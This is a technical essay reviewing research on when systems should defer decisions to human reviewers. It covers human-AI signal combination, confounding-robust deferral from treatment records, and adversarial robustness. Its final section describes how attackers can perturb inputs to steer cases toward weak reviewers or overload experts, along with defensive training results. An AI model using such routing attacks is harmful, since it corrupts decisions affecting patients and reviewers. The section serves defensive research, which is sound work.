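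The other condition is data on how the two parties behave together. On the platform, a few hundred labelled posts with both parties' probabilities would show that disputed posts break the rules only 40% of the time. Peng and colleagues give learning to defer as an example of a method that uses such joint data. Each interval for a reviewer's accuracy on a case type draws on the same kind of information, so a box set can support guarantees that calibration can't. An organization that only shows people an AI's probability and lets them decide has neither independence nor joint data. Peng and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis in which most studies of human-AI collaboration failed to document *complementarity*, meaning a team that outperforms both its members. Their theorem suggests that complementarity would be hard to ensure even if people had no biases.

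It can also help to have the team produce a set of plausible answers instead of choosing one. In *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), a human and an AI construct this set jointly. The method aims to avoid "counterfactual harm", where the AI's involvement spoils an answer the human would have got right, and it has versions for finite samples. The joint sets outperformed those of either party alone across the domains tested. But a moderator has to either remove a post or leave it up, and a set that contains both options doesn't tell them which to do.

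Whether a team can have such a guarantee also depends on the loss. Peng and colleagues note that averaging the parties' probabilities is safe when the team is judged by squared error, the squared distance between the probability and the outcome. The average's loss can't exceed the average of the parties' losses, so it can't exceed the larger one. On the platform with satire and slang, each party alone has an expected squared error of 0.113, while their average has 0.101. But the averaged probability on satire and slang is 64%, so a team that acts on it removes those posts and scores 84%. Averaging therefore makes the decisions worse even though it improves the probabilities. It is an open question whether other losses allow such guarantees and whether the theorem extends to more than two labels.

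### An AI whose signal may not track the truth

Byun and Wilder (2026) also use squared error as their main measure in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, where they study when a person can safely use an AI of uncertain quality. This reverses the usual roles in deferral to an unfamiliar reviewer, because the person knows how good their own judgment is but not how good the AI is. For example, a scientist might ask a language model to predict the effect of an experiment that nobody has run.

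Let $\theta$ be the unknown quantity, $\phi_H$ the human's signal about it and $\phi_{AI}$ the AI's. In the basic model, all three are normally distributed around zero, and $\phi_H$ is scaled to equal the best guess the human can make alone. The uncertainty set fixes every variance and covariance except the covariance between $\phi_{AI}$ and $\theta$. Byun and Wilder think this is realistic because a scientist can ask a language model for as many predictions as she likes and compare them with her own, but she has to run experiments to find out the truth.

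Three quantities determine what the human can guarantee:

- $\delta$ is the lowest plausible covariance between the AI's signal and the truth.
- $\gamma$ is the highest plausible covariance between the human's errors and the AI's, with the truth held fixed.
- $s=\mathrm{Var}(\phi_H\mid\theta)/\mathrm{Var}(\phi_H)$ is the human noise share, the part of the variation in the human's signal that doesn't reflect the truth.

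Suppose the human's new estimate is $\phi_H+b\,\phi_{AI}$, with some weight $b$ on the AI's signal. Compared with using $\phi_H$ alone, expected squared error changes by

$$b^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\phi_{AI})-2b\,\mathrm{Cov}(\theta-\phi_H,\ \phi_{AI}).$$

The covariance in this expression measures how well the AI's signal predicts the error that the human would otherwise make. Byun and Wilder show that it is never less than $\delta s-\gamma$ over the set. A positive weight therefore reduces the loss for every AI in the set if and only if

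$$\gamma<\delta s,$$

and the largest reduction that such a rule can guarantee is

$$\frac{(\delta s-\gamma)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(\phi_{AI})}.$$

With $\delta=0.4$, a noise share of $s=0.5$, $\gamma=0.1$ and an AI signal with variance 1, the margin $\delta s-\gamma$ is 0.1. The best weight is 0.1, and the guaranteed gain is 0.01. If the truth also has variance 1, the human working alone has a loss of 0.5, so the team is guaranteed to reduce that loss by at least 2%.

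If the human's and the AI's errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, the condition holds for any positive $\delta$. If they are positively correlated, the AI must track the truth better, or the human must be noisier, for the condition to hold. Byun and Wilder see this as a shift from complementarity towards automation, because the case for using the AI then depends on the human's weakness.

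The condition has a simpler form. In this model $\gamma$ and $\delta$ aren't separate judgments: the covariance between the two signals is known, and it equals $\gamma+(1-s)\delta$. Substituting this into $\gamma<\delta s$ gives

$$\delta>\mathrm{Cov}(\phi_H,\phi_{AI}).$$

The AI's signal must be more closely related to the truth than to what the human already thinks. In the numerical example, the covariance between the signals is 0.3, and $\delta$ is 0.1 higher. The guaranteed gain comes from this difference.

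This resembles the worst-case rule for a box set, which defers when the lower end of the reviewer's accuracy interval is above the model's accuracy. If the AI's covariance with the truth could be from 0.2 to 0.8, no nonzero weight is safe, even though an AI at 0.8 would be very useful. If the covariance is certainly below 0.3, the human can gain by putting a negative weight on the AI's signal, in effect discounting the part of their own view that the AI shares. Byun and Wilder's "only if" applies only to positive weights, so it doesn't rule this out.

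Someone who knew the covariance exactly could benefit whenever it differed from 0.3. If the true covariance were 0.6, the best weight on the AI's signal would reduce the loss by 0.09, while the cautious weight of 0.1 would reduce it by 0.05.

Byun and Wilder also consider yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to pay for an experiment that is worthwhile only if the effect exceeds some threshold. Their rule computes cautious bounds on the probability of success and compares them with the ratio of cost to payoff. It overrules the human's decision to decline only if the lower bound is at least this ratio, and the decision to invest only if the upper bound is at most this ratio. Under the same condition, $\gamma<\delta s$, the rule does at least as well on average as the human alone for every AI in the set. The no-free-lunch theorem doesn't apply because the designer knows how the two signals vary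 together and knows a lower limit on how closely the AI's signal tracks the truth.

### Forecasts by people and language models

Byun and Wilder then asked whether people's errors and language models' errors have the favourable structure. They compared 7,383 human forecasts on 181 questions from ForecastBench, a forecasting benchmark, with forecasts by GPT-5. They also compared people's predictions of effect sizes in 43 survey experiments from the TESS project with predictions by GPT-5-mini. Besides a plain request, they tried several prompts meant to make the AI's errors differ from people's. The "contrarian" prompt told the model to move in the opposite direction from typical forecasters.

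| Data and prompt | AI's squared error | Correlation of human and AI errors | Human alone, after calibration | Robust combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, plain | 0.451 | 0.963 | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| ForecastBench, contrarian | 0.216 | 0.498 | 0.154 | 0.153 |
| TESS, plain | 0.0285 | 0.216 | 0.00524 | 0.00510 |
| TESS, predict and correct human error | 0.0230 | 0.175 | 0.00524 | 0.00520 |
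| TESS, contrarian | 0.0351 | −0.338 | 0.00524 | 0.00490 |

With the plain prompt, the AI's errors were positively correlated with the human's on both datasets. Of 12 pairings of prompt and dataset, only the contrarian prompt on TESS made the correlation negative. It also reduced the loss the most, by 6.5%, although the AI's own predictions became worse. This fits the theory that a less accurate AI can be more useful if its errors offset the human's. But the correlation doesn't explain everything. Asking GPT-5-mini to predict and correct human error lowered both the correlation and the AI's own error, yet the human and AI together did slightly worse than with the plain prompt. With 43 experiments, differences of this size may be due to chance.

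The ForecastBench figures need more caution. On questions where both forecasts and outcomes lie between 0 and 1, always answering 50% gives a squared error of at most 0.25. The uncalibrated human forecasts had an error of 0.514. GPT-5's error more than halved when the prompt asked for the opposite of a typical forecast, so something about the questions or the scoring must be unusual.

The correlation of 0.963 may also overstate how much the forecasters' judgments have in common. The prompts define a forecaster's error as the outcome minus the forecast. If the correlation uses the same definition, two forecasters who both stay close to 50% will have nearly identical errors, even if their small departures from 50% are unrelated, because the same outcome makes up most of both errors. The theory's $\gamma$ holds the truth fixed, which removes this shared part. So a high correlation between raw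 errors doesn't by itself show that the condition fails.

The pattern was clearer in simulations, where the model's assumptions hold by construction. With an error correlation of 0.8, the robust combination beat the human alone only when the human's signal was noisier than the AI's. However, the procedure estimated the relevant covariance from 500 cases with known answers and then halved it. Halving the estimate is cautious, but it doesn't ensure that the true covariance is at least that large.

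Joint records are supposed to supply that limit, but they may not apply to a new topic. Byun and Wilder fitted a combination of human and AI predictions on all but one topic and tested it on the topic left out. For TESS experiments on immigration attitudes, its squared error was 0.00294, about six times the error of a combination fitted to that topic (0.00047). For experiments on agenda setting, the two errors were almost equal, and on some ForecastBench questions the combination fitted to other topics did better. They found no consistent way to predict which topics would transfer well.

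### Swapping the roles

The algebra of Byun and Wilder's model is the same whichever signal comes from a person, so their condition still holds when the reviewer's accuracy is the uncertain one. Suppose a hospital knows its model well and has just hired a radiologist who rates her suspicion of pneumonia on a numerical scale. Her ratings are sure to improve the model's estimates if their lowest plausible covariance with the truth exceeds their covariance with the model's calibrated output.

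The hospital can estimate the covariance between the radiologist's ratings and the model's predictions from films that have no confirmed diagnosis, so it doesn't have to pay several other radiologists to label them. But each of her ratings takes time, whereas an AI makes predictions quickly, so assuming the covariance is known is less realistic for her than for an AI. The lower limit on how closely her ratings track the truth still has to come from labelled films or from evidence about similar radiologists.

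The result also concerns a weighted combination judged by squared error, which requires the reviewer to read every film. In deferral, a rule that treats all cases of a type alike is equally accurate whether or not she and the model make the same mistakes on those cases. If the model is right on 80% of type 2 cases and the reviewer on 88%, deferring them all raises accuracy on them by 8 percentage points, however much their errors overlap.

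The overlap between the reviewer's errors and the model's determines how much the hospital could gain by dividing the type more finely. A perfect rejector would choose correctly whenever at least one of them is right. If the reviewer errs only where the model also errs, it would score 88% on type 2, the same as deferring every case. It would score 97.6% if their errors are independent, and 100% if they never err on the same case. A hospital could therefore measure the overlap before paying for the extra records that finer case types require.

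## Worst-case deferral learned from past human decisions

So far, every interval for the reviewer's accuracy has come from cases with a known right answer. Treatment records rarely contain one. If a doctor gave a patient a drug, the file shows whether the patient recovered, but no record shows what would have happened without the drug. Bail and welfare records have the same gap. A hospital can therefore see how a doctor's patients fared, but not how often she chose the better treatment. If an AI would have treated some patients differently, the hospital can't even see how patients would have fared on average under the AI's choices.

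Suppose 1,000 patients look alike in a hospital's records. Their doctor gave half of them a drug, and 70% of those patients recovered, compared with 50% of the rest, so her overall recovery rate was 60%. If she chose who got the drug by tossing a coin, about 70% of all such patients would recover on it, and an AI that always prescribed it would achieve a recovery rate 10 points higher than hers. But she may have given the drug to patients who seemed stronger, based on something she noticed but didn't record. Part of the 20-point difference would then be due to their strength. A factor like this, which affects both the decision and the outcome but is missing from the records, is called a *hidden confounder*. Mozannar and Sontag point out that privacy can be one reason a model lacks information the reviewer has.

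### Limiting the influence of hidden information

The *propensity score* $e(x)$ is the share of patients with recorded features $x$ who received the drug, here 0.5. The true propensity $e(x,u)$ also depends on the hidden factor $u$. The *marginal sensitivity model*, which the statistician Zhiqiang Tan introduced in 2006, assumes that the hidden factor can change the odds of treatment by at most a factor of $\Lambda$ in either direction:

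$$\frac1\Lambda\;\le\;\frac{e(x,u)}{1-e(x,u)}\Big/\frac{e(x)}{1-e(x)}\;\le\;\Lambda.$$

At $\Lambda=1$ there is no hidden confounding. If the recorded propensity is 0.5 and $\Lambda=2$, the true odds of treatment lie between 1/2 and 2, so the true propensity lies between 1/3 and 2/3.

To estimate how many patients would recover if all of them got the drug, an analyst can count each treated patient several times, using a weight $W$ equal to 1 divided by her chance of treatment. A patient with a 1/3 chance of getting the drug stands in for three patients like her, of whom two went without it. The model limits these weights to

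$$1+\frac1\Lambda\Big(\frac1{e(x)}-1\Big)\;\le\;W\;\le\;1+\Lambda\Big(\frac1{e(x)}-1\Big),$$

which in the example is between 1.5 and 3.

The 500 treated patients have to stand in for all 1,000, so their weights must add up to 1,000. The estimated recovery rate is lowest when the 150 who didn't recover each count three times. They then represent 450 patients, which leaves 550 who recovered, or 55%. The rate is highest, at 77.5%, when the 150 each count 1.5 times. The same calculation for withholding the drug gives a range from 37.5% to 62.5%.

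In the earlier examples, the hospital knew the model's accuracy but was unsure of the reviewer's. Here the doctor's average outcome is known, apart from sampling error, as long as she keeps deciding as she has. The uncertainty is about the AI, so a cautious rule tends to defer more often rather than less.

### Worst-case regret against a baseline

*Confounding-Robust Deferral Policy Learning* (Gao and Yin, 2025; earlier titled *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement with Human-AI Teams*) turns this into a minimax problem. The uncertainty set $\mathcal W$ contains every assignment of weights that the sensitivity model allows. Gao and Yin measure regret against a baseline policy that the designer chooses in advance, such as a fixed protocol, rather than against the best rule in hindsight.

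Let $\phi(x)$ be the probability of deferring a patient with features $x$, $\pi(a\mid x)$ the AI's probability of choosing treatment $a$, $\pi_0$ the baseline and $c$ the cost of a deferral. If higher outcomes are better, the objective takes the form

$$\max_{\phi,\pi}\;\min_{W\in\mathcal W}\;\frac1n\sum_i\Big[\phi(x_i)(y_i-c)+\big(1-\phi(x_i)\big)\,\pi(a_i\mid x_i)\,W_i\,y_i-\pi_0(a_i\mid x_i)\,W_i\,y_i\Big].$$

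Gao and Yin count losses instead of gains, so they solve the same problem by minimizing the largest regret. The weights appear only in the terms for the AI and the baseline. The doctor's term uses the outcomes $y_i$ of her own patients, which need no reweighting.

For a given rule, the opponent in this game chooses the weights. It gives large weights to bad outcomes in cases where the AI would have given the same treatment as the doctor, and to good outcomes in cases where the baseline would have given the same treatment as the doctor. Training then adjusts $\phi$ and $\pi$ to do better under those weights, and the opponent chooses new ones.

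The formula implies that, if the baseline is the doctor's own record and there is no penalty for deferring, the system should defer a type of patient when the doctor's average outcome is better than the worst plausible outcome under the AI's treatment. At $\Lambda=2$ the drug might cure only 55%, compared with the doctor's 60%, so the system defers. At $\Lambda=1.5$ the drug cures at least 62.5%, so the AI prescribes it to everyone. The decision changes at $\Lambda=5/3$. This is the lower-bound rule for a box set with the roles of the human and the AI reversed.

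Suppose the baseline is a protocol under which nobody gets the drug. At $\Lambda=2$, that protocol could have a recovery rate of up to 62.5%. Deferring to the doctor could therefore do 2.5 points worse than the baseline, and prescribing the drug to everyone could do 7.5 points worse. Following the protocol has no regret, so the system withholds the drug, although only half the untreated patients in the records recovered.

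The guarantee of improvement over the existing human policy holds only if regret is measured against the doctor's policy. Deferring every patient reproduces her decisions, so its regret is zero for any weights in the set, and a rule that minimizes the worst-case regret can't do worse than zero. If the true weights are in the set, the system does at least as well as the doctor, up to sampling error, and does better whenever the worst-case gain is positive. The guarantee fails if the designer has set $\Lambda$ too low.

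Sampling error can be large because the method relies on weights. If the doctor gave a treatment to only 5% of similar patients, each patient who received it already counts 20 times. With $\Lambda=2$, the opponent can raise that to 39 or lower it to 10.5, so a few patients may determine what the system learns. Ghoummaid and Shalit (2024) also object in *When to Act and When to Ask* that the weighted objective uses only cases where the proposed policy largely agrees with what the doctor did, and that it has no model of outcomes to estimate the rest.

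Gao and Yin also extend their system to choose among individual doctors with different expertise. I think this makes the confounding problem harder, because the hospital must also ask why each patient saw a particular doctor.

### Deferral costs from causal bounds

Ghoummaid and Shalit start from the same sensitivity model but don't weight individual patients in the final objective. They first use outcome models and propensities to estimate an upper bound $U_a(x)$ and a lower bound $L_a(x)$ on the average outcome of each treatment $a$ for patients with features $x$. A simple rule would choose the better treatment when the two treatments' intervals don't overlap and defer when they do. They compare their method with this rule, and object that the rule learns nothing about the doctor's strengths and weaknesses.

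Their method, CARED, assigns a cost to each possible decision. Choosing treatment $a$ costs

$$C(x,a)=U_{1-a}(x)-L_a(x),$$

the most that the patient could lose by not getting the other treatment. If the doctor chose treatment $m$ and the outcome was $y$, the "conservative" cost of deferral is $L_{1-m}(x)-y$. The "optimistic" version replaces $L$ with $U$, which makes deferral more expensive. In either version, deferral is cheap when the doctor's patients did well compared with what the other treatment might have achieved. CARED turns the costs into training weights and fits a network with three outputs (drug, no drug and defer), using Mozannar and Sontag's training formula.

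The conservative costs heavily favour the doctor. In the example at $\Lambda=2$, prescribing the drug has a cost of $62.5-55=7.5$. Deferral has an average cost of $37.5-70=-32.5$ for the patients she treated and $55-50=5$ for the others. Its overall average is $-13.75$, which is lower than $7.5$, so the system defers.

At $\Lambda=1.5$, the system still defers even though the drug is now sure to cure at least 62.5% of patients, more than the doctor's 60%. It defers because deferral has a loss of $-7.9$, lower than the $-4.2$ for prescribing the drug. The loss compares the doctor's results with the worst that the other treatment could have done, but compares the AI's choice with the best that the other treatment could have done.

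This seems to conflict with Ghoummaid and Shalit's theorem that minimizing their costs does at least as well as both the doctor and the simple overlap rule. But the theorem applies to decisions made separately for each recorded patient, whose treatment and outcome are already known. A deployed system has only a patient's features, so it has to minimize the average cost over patients with the same features. The theorem also requires each patient's own outcome under each treatment to lie within the bounds. Bounds on the average outcome don't guarantee this, and if the only outcomes are recovery and no recovery, the bounds usually exclude both.

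Using the optimistic costs avoids the mistake in this example, because the cost of deferral is then 6.7 at $\Lambda=1.5$. Ghoummaid and Shalit recommend choosing between the versions based on the application.

### Overlap as a deferral score

*A Causal Target for Learning to Defer Under Hidden Confounding* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) criticizes CARED mainly because its deferral cost depends on individual outcomes, which are noisy. Suppose the average outcome is between 5 and 15 without treatment and between 8 and 18 with it, and the doctor treats the patient. If the patient's outcome is 17, the conservative cost of deferral is $-12$. If it is 9, the cost is $-4$, even though the decision is the same.

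Li and colleagues therefore build the training target from the two intervals alone. The deferral score is the length of their overlap divided by the length of their union:

$$p_{\text{defer}}=\frac{|I_0\cap I_1|}{|I_0\cup I_1|}=\frac{7}{13}\approx0.54.$$

For the two treatments, they take the distance between the midpoints of the intervals, here 3, and divide it by the length of the union. A logistic formula then gives treatment a score of

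$$p_1=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2\cdot 3/13}}\approx0.61$$

and no treatment the remaining 0.39. They train a network to reproduce all three scores.

Although the paper calls these scores probabilities, the system picks the option with the highest score rather than choosing at random. In this example it treats, because treatment scores 0.61 and deferral 0.54, even though the average outcome could be 7 points worse with treatment than without. When the two intervals are equally wide, the system defers only if their midpoints differ by less than about a quarter of that width.

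Ignoring individual outcomes makes the target more stable, but those outcomes are also the direct evidence of how well the doctor does. With enough data, the noise in CARED's costs averages out, and the costs reflect her actual results. In Li and colleagues' target, individual outcomes affect deferral only through the bounds on the treatments, so the target doesn't specifically favor deferring to a doctor who uses hidden information well. Their theoretical guarantee limits how much worse the trained network can do than a policy that follows the target exactly, but it doesn't establish how good that policy is.

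### What more uncertainty does to the decision

The table applies the three methods to the 1,000 patients, assuming unlimited data and a network that fits perfectly.

| | $\Lambda=1.5$ | $\Lambda=2$ | $\Lambda=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery if everyone gets the drug | 62.5–75.0% | 55.0–77.5% | 43.8–81.3% |
| Recovery if nobody gets it | 41.7–58.3% | 37.5–62.5% | 31.3–68.8% |
| Gao and Yin, doctor as baseline | Drug | Defer | Defer |
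| Gao and Yin, no drug as baseline | Drug | No drug | No drug |
| Ghoummaid and Shalit, conservative | Defer | Defer | Defer |
| Ghoummaid and Shalit, optimistic | Drug | Drug | Defer |
| Li and colleagues | Drug | Drug | Drug |

At $\Lambda=2$, the same records and the same assumption about hidden confounding lead to all three possible decisions, depending on the method. Gao and Yin's method falls back on the baseline its designer has chosen. CARED increasingly favours deferring to the doctor as the bounds widen. Li and colleagues' method keeps prescribing the drug until $\Lambda$ reaches about 9, because the drug's interval has the higher midpoint. In that method, uncertainty brings the two treatments' scores closer together and usually raises the score for deferral. This resembles randomization, but the decision is fixed.

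Ghoummaid and Shalit favour the doctor because hidden confounders are, by definition, factors that influenced her, so she had access to them. But she may not have used them well. For example, she might have withheld the drug from patients who seemed unlikely to complain. Her recorded average includes the results of her bad reasons as well as her good ones. When the same doctor will take the deferred cases, I think the AI should be compared with that average, as it is in Gao and Yin's method when the doctor is the baseline.

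A fixed protocol makes sense as the baseline if the organization must justify every departure from it, perhaps because a regulator approved it. But with a wide enough uncertainty set, the system will follow the protocol even where the doctor has been getting better results.

### Results in simulation

All three papers rely on simulated outcomes, since only a simulation can show what the other treatment would have done. Gao and Yin's main simulation has five recorded features and one hidden factor, which is whether treatment would help the patient. When treatment would help, the simulated doctor's odds of treating are $e^{2.5}$ (about 12) times the nominal odds. Otherwise, they are about one-twelfth of the nominal odds. If the nominal propensity is 0.5, the doctor chooses the better option 92% of the time.

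Ghoummaid and Shalit repeated this experiment with 2,000 training patients, 10,000 test patients and ten runs. They varied the assumed $\Lambda$ from about 1 to 55. CARED did better than the simulated doctor at every value. Gao and Yin's method did better only at values around 12 and was noticeably worse than the doctor at many others.

The poor results at high values of $\Lambda$ are consistent with Gao and Yin's guarantee. The experiment measured regret against a baseline that treats nobody, and a guarantee against that baseline doesn't ensure performance as good as the doctor's. At low values, the uncertainty set leaves out the true weights, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

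Li and colleagues used a version of the same simulation but reached a different conclusion about CARED. They report that its performance deteriorates significantly when the assumed $\Lambda$ is far from 12, while their own method stays stable. Each team ran its competitors' methods itself, and neither paper explains the discrepancy. Someone choosing between these methods can't rely on either robustness claim without an independent replication.

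The simulation may also contain less hidden information than it appears to. In the formulas Ghoummaid and Shalit give, the random noise is the same for both treatments, so treatment helps whenever a weighted sum of the recorded features is below 0 and harms whenever it is above 1. The unrecorded variable matters only between those values. By my calculation from their parameters, about 8% of patients fall in that range, and for the other 92%, a sufficiently flexible model could learn from the records alone which option is better. The value of 12 describes how far the doctor departs from a nominal logistic formula, which for most patients is not the same as the influence of hidden information.

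A second test uses the features of real infants from a trial of intensive child care for premature babies of low birth weight. Ghoummaid and Shalit simulated the outcomes and removed one feature to create confounding. They made the simulated expert perfect for the 59% of infants whose mothers had worked during pregnancy. CARED did best when it deferred about 60% of cases, which suggests that it had learned where the expert was reliable. At high values of $\Lambda$, its results approached the expert's. Gao and Yin's method deferred only a small fraction of cases. The comparison may favour CARED somewhat, because Ghoummaid and Shalit tuned its training settings separately for each $\Lambda$ but describe a single group of settings for Gao and Yin's method.

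On the same kind of data, Li and colleagues' method achieved higher average outcomes than nearly all the other learned policies and deferred less than a third as often as CARED. Raising the weight on the deferral part of the training loss made the method defer more often, while average outcomes stayed about the same. A network that matched the target exactly would defer equally often at any positive weight, so the trained networks must be only approximating it.

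### Choosing the bound

More records reduce sampling error, but they can't reveal $\Lambda$. In the example, the doctor may have chosen patients at random, in which case the drug would cure 70% of all patients. Or the doctor may have given it to stronger patients, in which case it would have cured only 40% of the untreated patients, and 55% of all patients. The records are equally consistent with both cases. Telling them apart would require the untreated patients' results on the drug, which nobody observed. A randomized trial would provide such results, but it would also measure the drug's effect directly and remove most of the need for a bound.

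The choice of $\Lambda$ therefore rests on judgment. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) describes policymakers choosing it from their prior beliefs about the strength of the confounding. Ghoummaid and Shalit say that analysts typically calibrate it against recorded factors. Suppose doctors gave the drug to 60% of frail patients and 40% of the rest, with equal numbers in each group. An analyst who ignored frailty would see a propensity of 0.5 for everyone, so her odds of treatment would be off by a factor of 1.5 in each group. If she believes that no unrecorded factor influences doctors more than frailty does, she can set $\Lambda$ to 1.5.

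This makes the judgment easier to discuss, but the judgment can still be wrong. The drug passes the worst-case test against the doctor at 1.5 and fails at 1.7, and a comparison with frailty can hardly distinguish between those values. The hidden factor may also be stronger than any recorded one, for example if the doctor relied mainly on how ill the patient looked.

Ghoummaid and Shalit suggest another approach, which is to adjust $\Lambda$ until the system defers as many cases as the staff can handle. This is practical, and the hospital can check the deferral rate directly. But $\Lambda$ then reflects the number of doctors available rather than a belief about confounding, so the hospital can't use it to support a worst-case guarantee.

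None of these ways of setting $\Lambda$ covers a change of doctor. Ghoummaid and Shalit acknowledge that their method can't directly accommodate a different expert, and that even the same expert may behave differently once the system is in use. If a new doctor gave the drug to a random half of the 1,000 patients, the bounds at $\Lambda=2$ would put her patients' recovery rate between 46% and 70%, and the hospital could no longer rely on the known figure of 60%.

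## Deferral when inputs are altered by an adversary

So far, the opponent in the minimax game has mostly stood for what the designer doesn't know, but someone who tampers with a deferral system's inputs is a real opponent. An *adversarial input* is one that somebody has changed slightly to make the system err, such as an X-ray with pixel changes too small for a person to notice. Research on this problem holds the reviewer's accuracy fixed and takes the worst case over small changes to the input.

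### What an attacker could gain

The rejector in a deferral system also reads the input, so an attacker can alter a case to send it to a weak reviewer or keep it away from a good one. An ordinary classifier doesn't have this vulnerability. In the example with three case types, moving every type 3 case from the reviewer to the model lowers accuracy on those cases from 75% to 60%, although the reviewer and the model are each as accurate as before.

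Researchers distinguish *untargeted* attacks, in which the adversary looks for whatever change does the most harm, from *targeted* attacks, in which the adversary tries to bring about one particular decision. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* gives the example of a specialist who is paid per case and whose ally steers extra cases to them. Montreuil (2026), in *Towards Robust Human–AI Decision-Making via Learning-to-Defer*, adds that an attacker might try to overload the human experts. Team accuracy doesn't measure overload. If a radiologist has time for only a fifth of the films, an attacker who sends her easy ones uses up that time even if she reads them all correctly.

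### The worst-case deferral loss

Let $B(x)$ contain every input within a fixed distance of $x$. In the image tests described below, this usually means that no pixel value changes by more than 8/255, or about 3% of its range. Let $c_j(x)$ be the expected loss if party $j$ decides case $x$, which is the party's chance of being wrong plus any charge for a reviewer's time. If the rejector picks party $r(x')$ when it receives the altered input $x'$, an attacker who knows these expected losses can cause a loss of

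$$\max_{x'\in B(x)}\;c_{r(x')}(x).$$

The alteration affects who decides the case, but the loss still depends on the original $x$. This assumes that the alteration is too small to affect anyone's answer.

Montreuil, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in One-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, replace the maximum with a sum. If $R(x)$ is the set of parties to which an attacker can send the case, their worst-case loss is on average

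$$L(x)=\sum_{j\in R(x)}c_j(x).$$

If the rejector makes the same choice throughout $B(x)$, the sum has one term and equals the ordinary deferral loss. Otherwise the sum can look too high. On type 2, the model is wrong on 20% of cases and the reviewer on 12%, so the sum is 32%. An attacker who knows only these averages would send every case to the model, causing errors on 20% of them.

The larger figure makes sense if the attacker knows which answers will be wrong, because the attacker can then pick a party that will err whenever there is one. The error rate would be 29.6% if the two parties' errors are independent, and 32%, the sum of their error rates, if they never err on the same case. The sum is an upper bound however their errors overlap.

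The earlier two-stage paper, which trains only the rejector, uses a stricter loss. If an attacker can change the rejector's choice, this loss adds up the costs of every party, including those the attacker can't make the rejector choose. With one model and one reviewer, the two losses are the same. The later paper trains the model and rejector together and counts each label the system could give as a separate party, so the loss also covers attacks that change the model's own answer.

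### Why training uses a smooth substitute

Neural networks learn through small adjustments that reduce a loss. The worst-case loss provides almost no guidance for these adjustments, because it stays constant until a decision changes and then jumps. Minimizing it exactly is also NP-hard.

Both papers therefore replace it in two steps. The first step uses a *margin loss*, which falls gradually as the right party's score moves ahead of the others. This loss still depends on the most harmful input in $B(x)$ and is difficult to minimize. The second step puts an upper bound on the margin loss for each party $j$:

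$$\Phi\big(r(x)/\rho,\,j\big)+\nu\max_{x'\in B(x)}\big\lVert\Delta_j(x')-\Delta_j(x)\big\rVert_2.$$

Here $\Phi$ is an ordinary training loss for choosing party $j$ on the unaltered input, and $\rho$ sets the scale of the scores. The list $\Delta_j(x)$ contains the differences between party $j$'s score and each of the other scores. The training objective is a weighted sum of this expression over all parties, with the most weight on the party with the lowest cost.

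The second term is a stability penalty. Suppose the reviewer's score is 2 points ahead of the model's on some film, and a permitted change could put it 1 point behind. That change would move the difference by 3 points, so the penalty is $3\nu$. If no permitted change can move the difference by more than half a point, the penalty is at most $0.5\nu$ and an attacker can't reverse the decision. The penalty doesn't depend on which party is ahead. It discourages any sharp change in the scores, including changes that would help the rejector separate similar cases that are best handled by different parties. This is a likely reason robust training lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs.

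The proof that the smooth expression is an upper bound requires $\nu$ to be at least $\sqrt{A-1}/\rho$, where $A$ is the number of possible actions. In one of the later paper's tests, with 13 actions and $\rho=1$, this minimum is about 3.5. A tighter calculation for the logistic loss used there lowers the minimum to 1, but the listed value of $\nu$ is 0.002. A value that small may work well in practice, and designers typically choose $\nu$ by cross-validation. With such a small value, however, a low training loss doesn't guarantee a low worst-case loss.

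### What the consistency theorems promise

A substitute loss is *consistent* if minimizing it also minimizes the original loss. Both papers prove a consistency bound for the margin loss. Apart from some correction terms, a trained system's excess worst-case loss is at most a constant times its excess margin loss. The two-stage bound also includes the model's own excess error, because training the rejector can't reduce that error.

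For the logistic loss, both papers give the constant as $\log 2$, or about 0.69, but this appears to be the reciprocal of the correct value. If the model is sure to be right and the reviewer is sure to be wrong, deferring has an excess loss of 1. The margin loss can be as low as $\log 2$ when the reviewer's score is only slightly higher than the model's, so the constant must be at least $1/\log 2$, or about 1.44. The corrected bound is weaker but has the same form.

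The theorems assume two things about the available rejectors. First, relabelling the parties in any available rejector produces another available rejector. Second, for every input $x$, some available rejector keeps all its scores at least $\rho$ apart, and in the same order, throughout $B(x)$. The two-stage paper notes that common families, including neural networks, meet the second condition for some $\rho$.

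Montreuil's claim that the earlier result proves defended systems recover the optimal policy even under attack is too strong in general, because the second assumption concerns one input at a time. Suppose two films differ by less than the permitted change, and the model is right on the first while the reviewer is right on the second. For either film alone, some rejector chooses correctly even under attack, but no rejector can do this for both, because an attacker can turn each film into the other.

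The bound corrects for this conflict with a term called the *minimizability gap*, which measures how much better one could do by choosing a separate rule for each input than by using one rule for all. Both papers say the gap vanishes if the rejector can represent any function. This holds for ordinary losses, where the decision on one film doesn't restrict the decision on another, but not for the two films here. If they are equally common, the best single rule sends both to the same party and is wrong half the time, whereas separate rules would never be wrong. The full guarantee therefore holds only if cases that need different decisions are far enough apart.

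The theorems apply to the margin loss, but the systems minimize the smooth loss. When $\nu$ is large enough, a very low smooth loss implies a low margin loss. But the smooth loss may never get close to the lowest possible margin loss, in which case the bound gives little information.

### Results when only the rejector is trained

The two-stage paper calls its method SARD and compares it with standard deferral training. The main test uses CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, and three simulated reviewers, who are assigned 58, 47 and 5 categories. Each reviewer is right 94% of the time on its assigned categories and guesses on the others.

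| Attack | Accuracy of the party the attack favours | Standard rule | SARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.8% | 67.0% |
| Untargeted | – | 17.2% | 49.8% |
| Towards the model | 61.0% | 61.1% | 64.8% |
| Towards reviewer 1 | 53.9% | 54.4% | 62.4% |
| Towards reviewer 2 | 45.1% | 45.4% | 62.1% |
| Towards reviewer 3 | 5.8% | 13.4% | 64.8% |

Targeted attacks gave the attacker nearly complete control of the standard rule. Except with the weakest reviewer, the team's accuracy was within half a percentage point of the accuracy of the party the attacker chose. SARD's accuracy stayed above 62% under every targeted attack.

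Under the test's assumption that alterations don't affect the model's answers, a system that never deferred would have scored 61.0%, the model's own accuracy, under any attack. This is 11 points more than SARD scored under the untargeted attack, so SARD is worthwhile only if enough inputs are unaltered.

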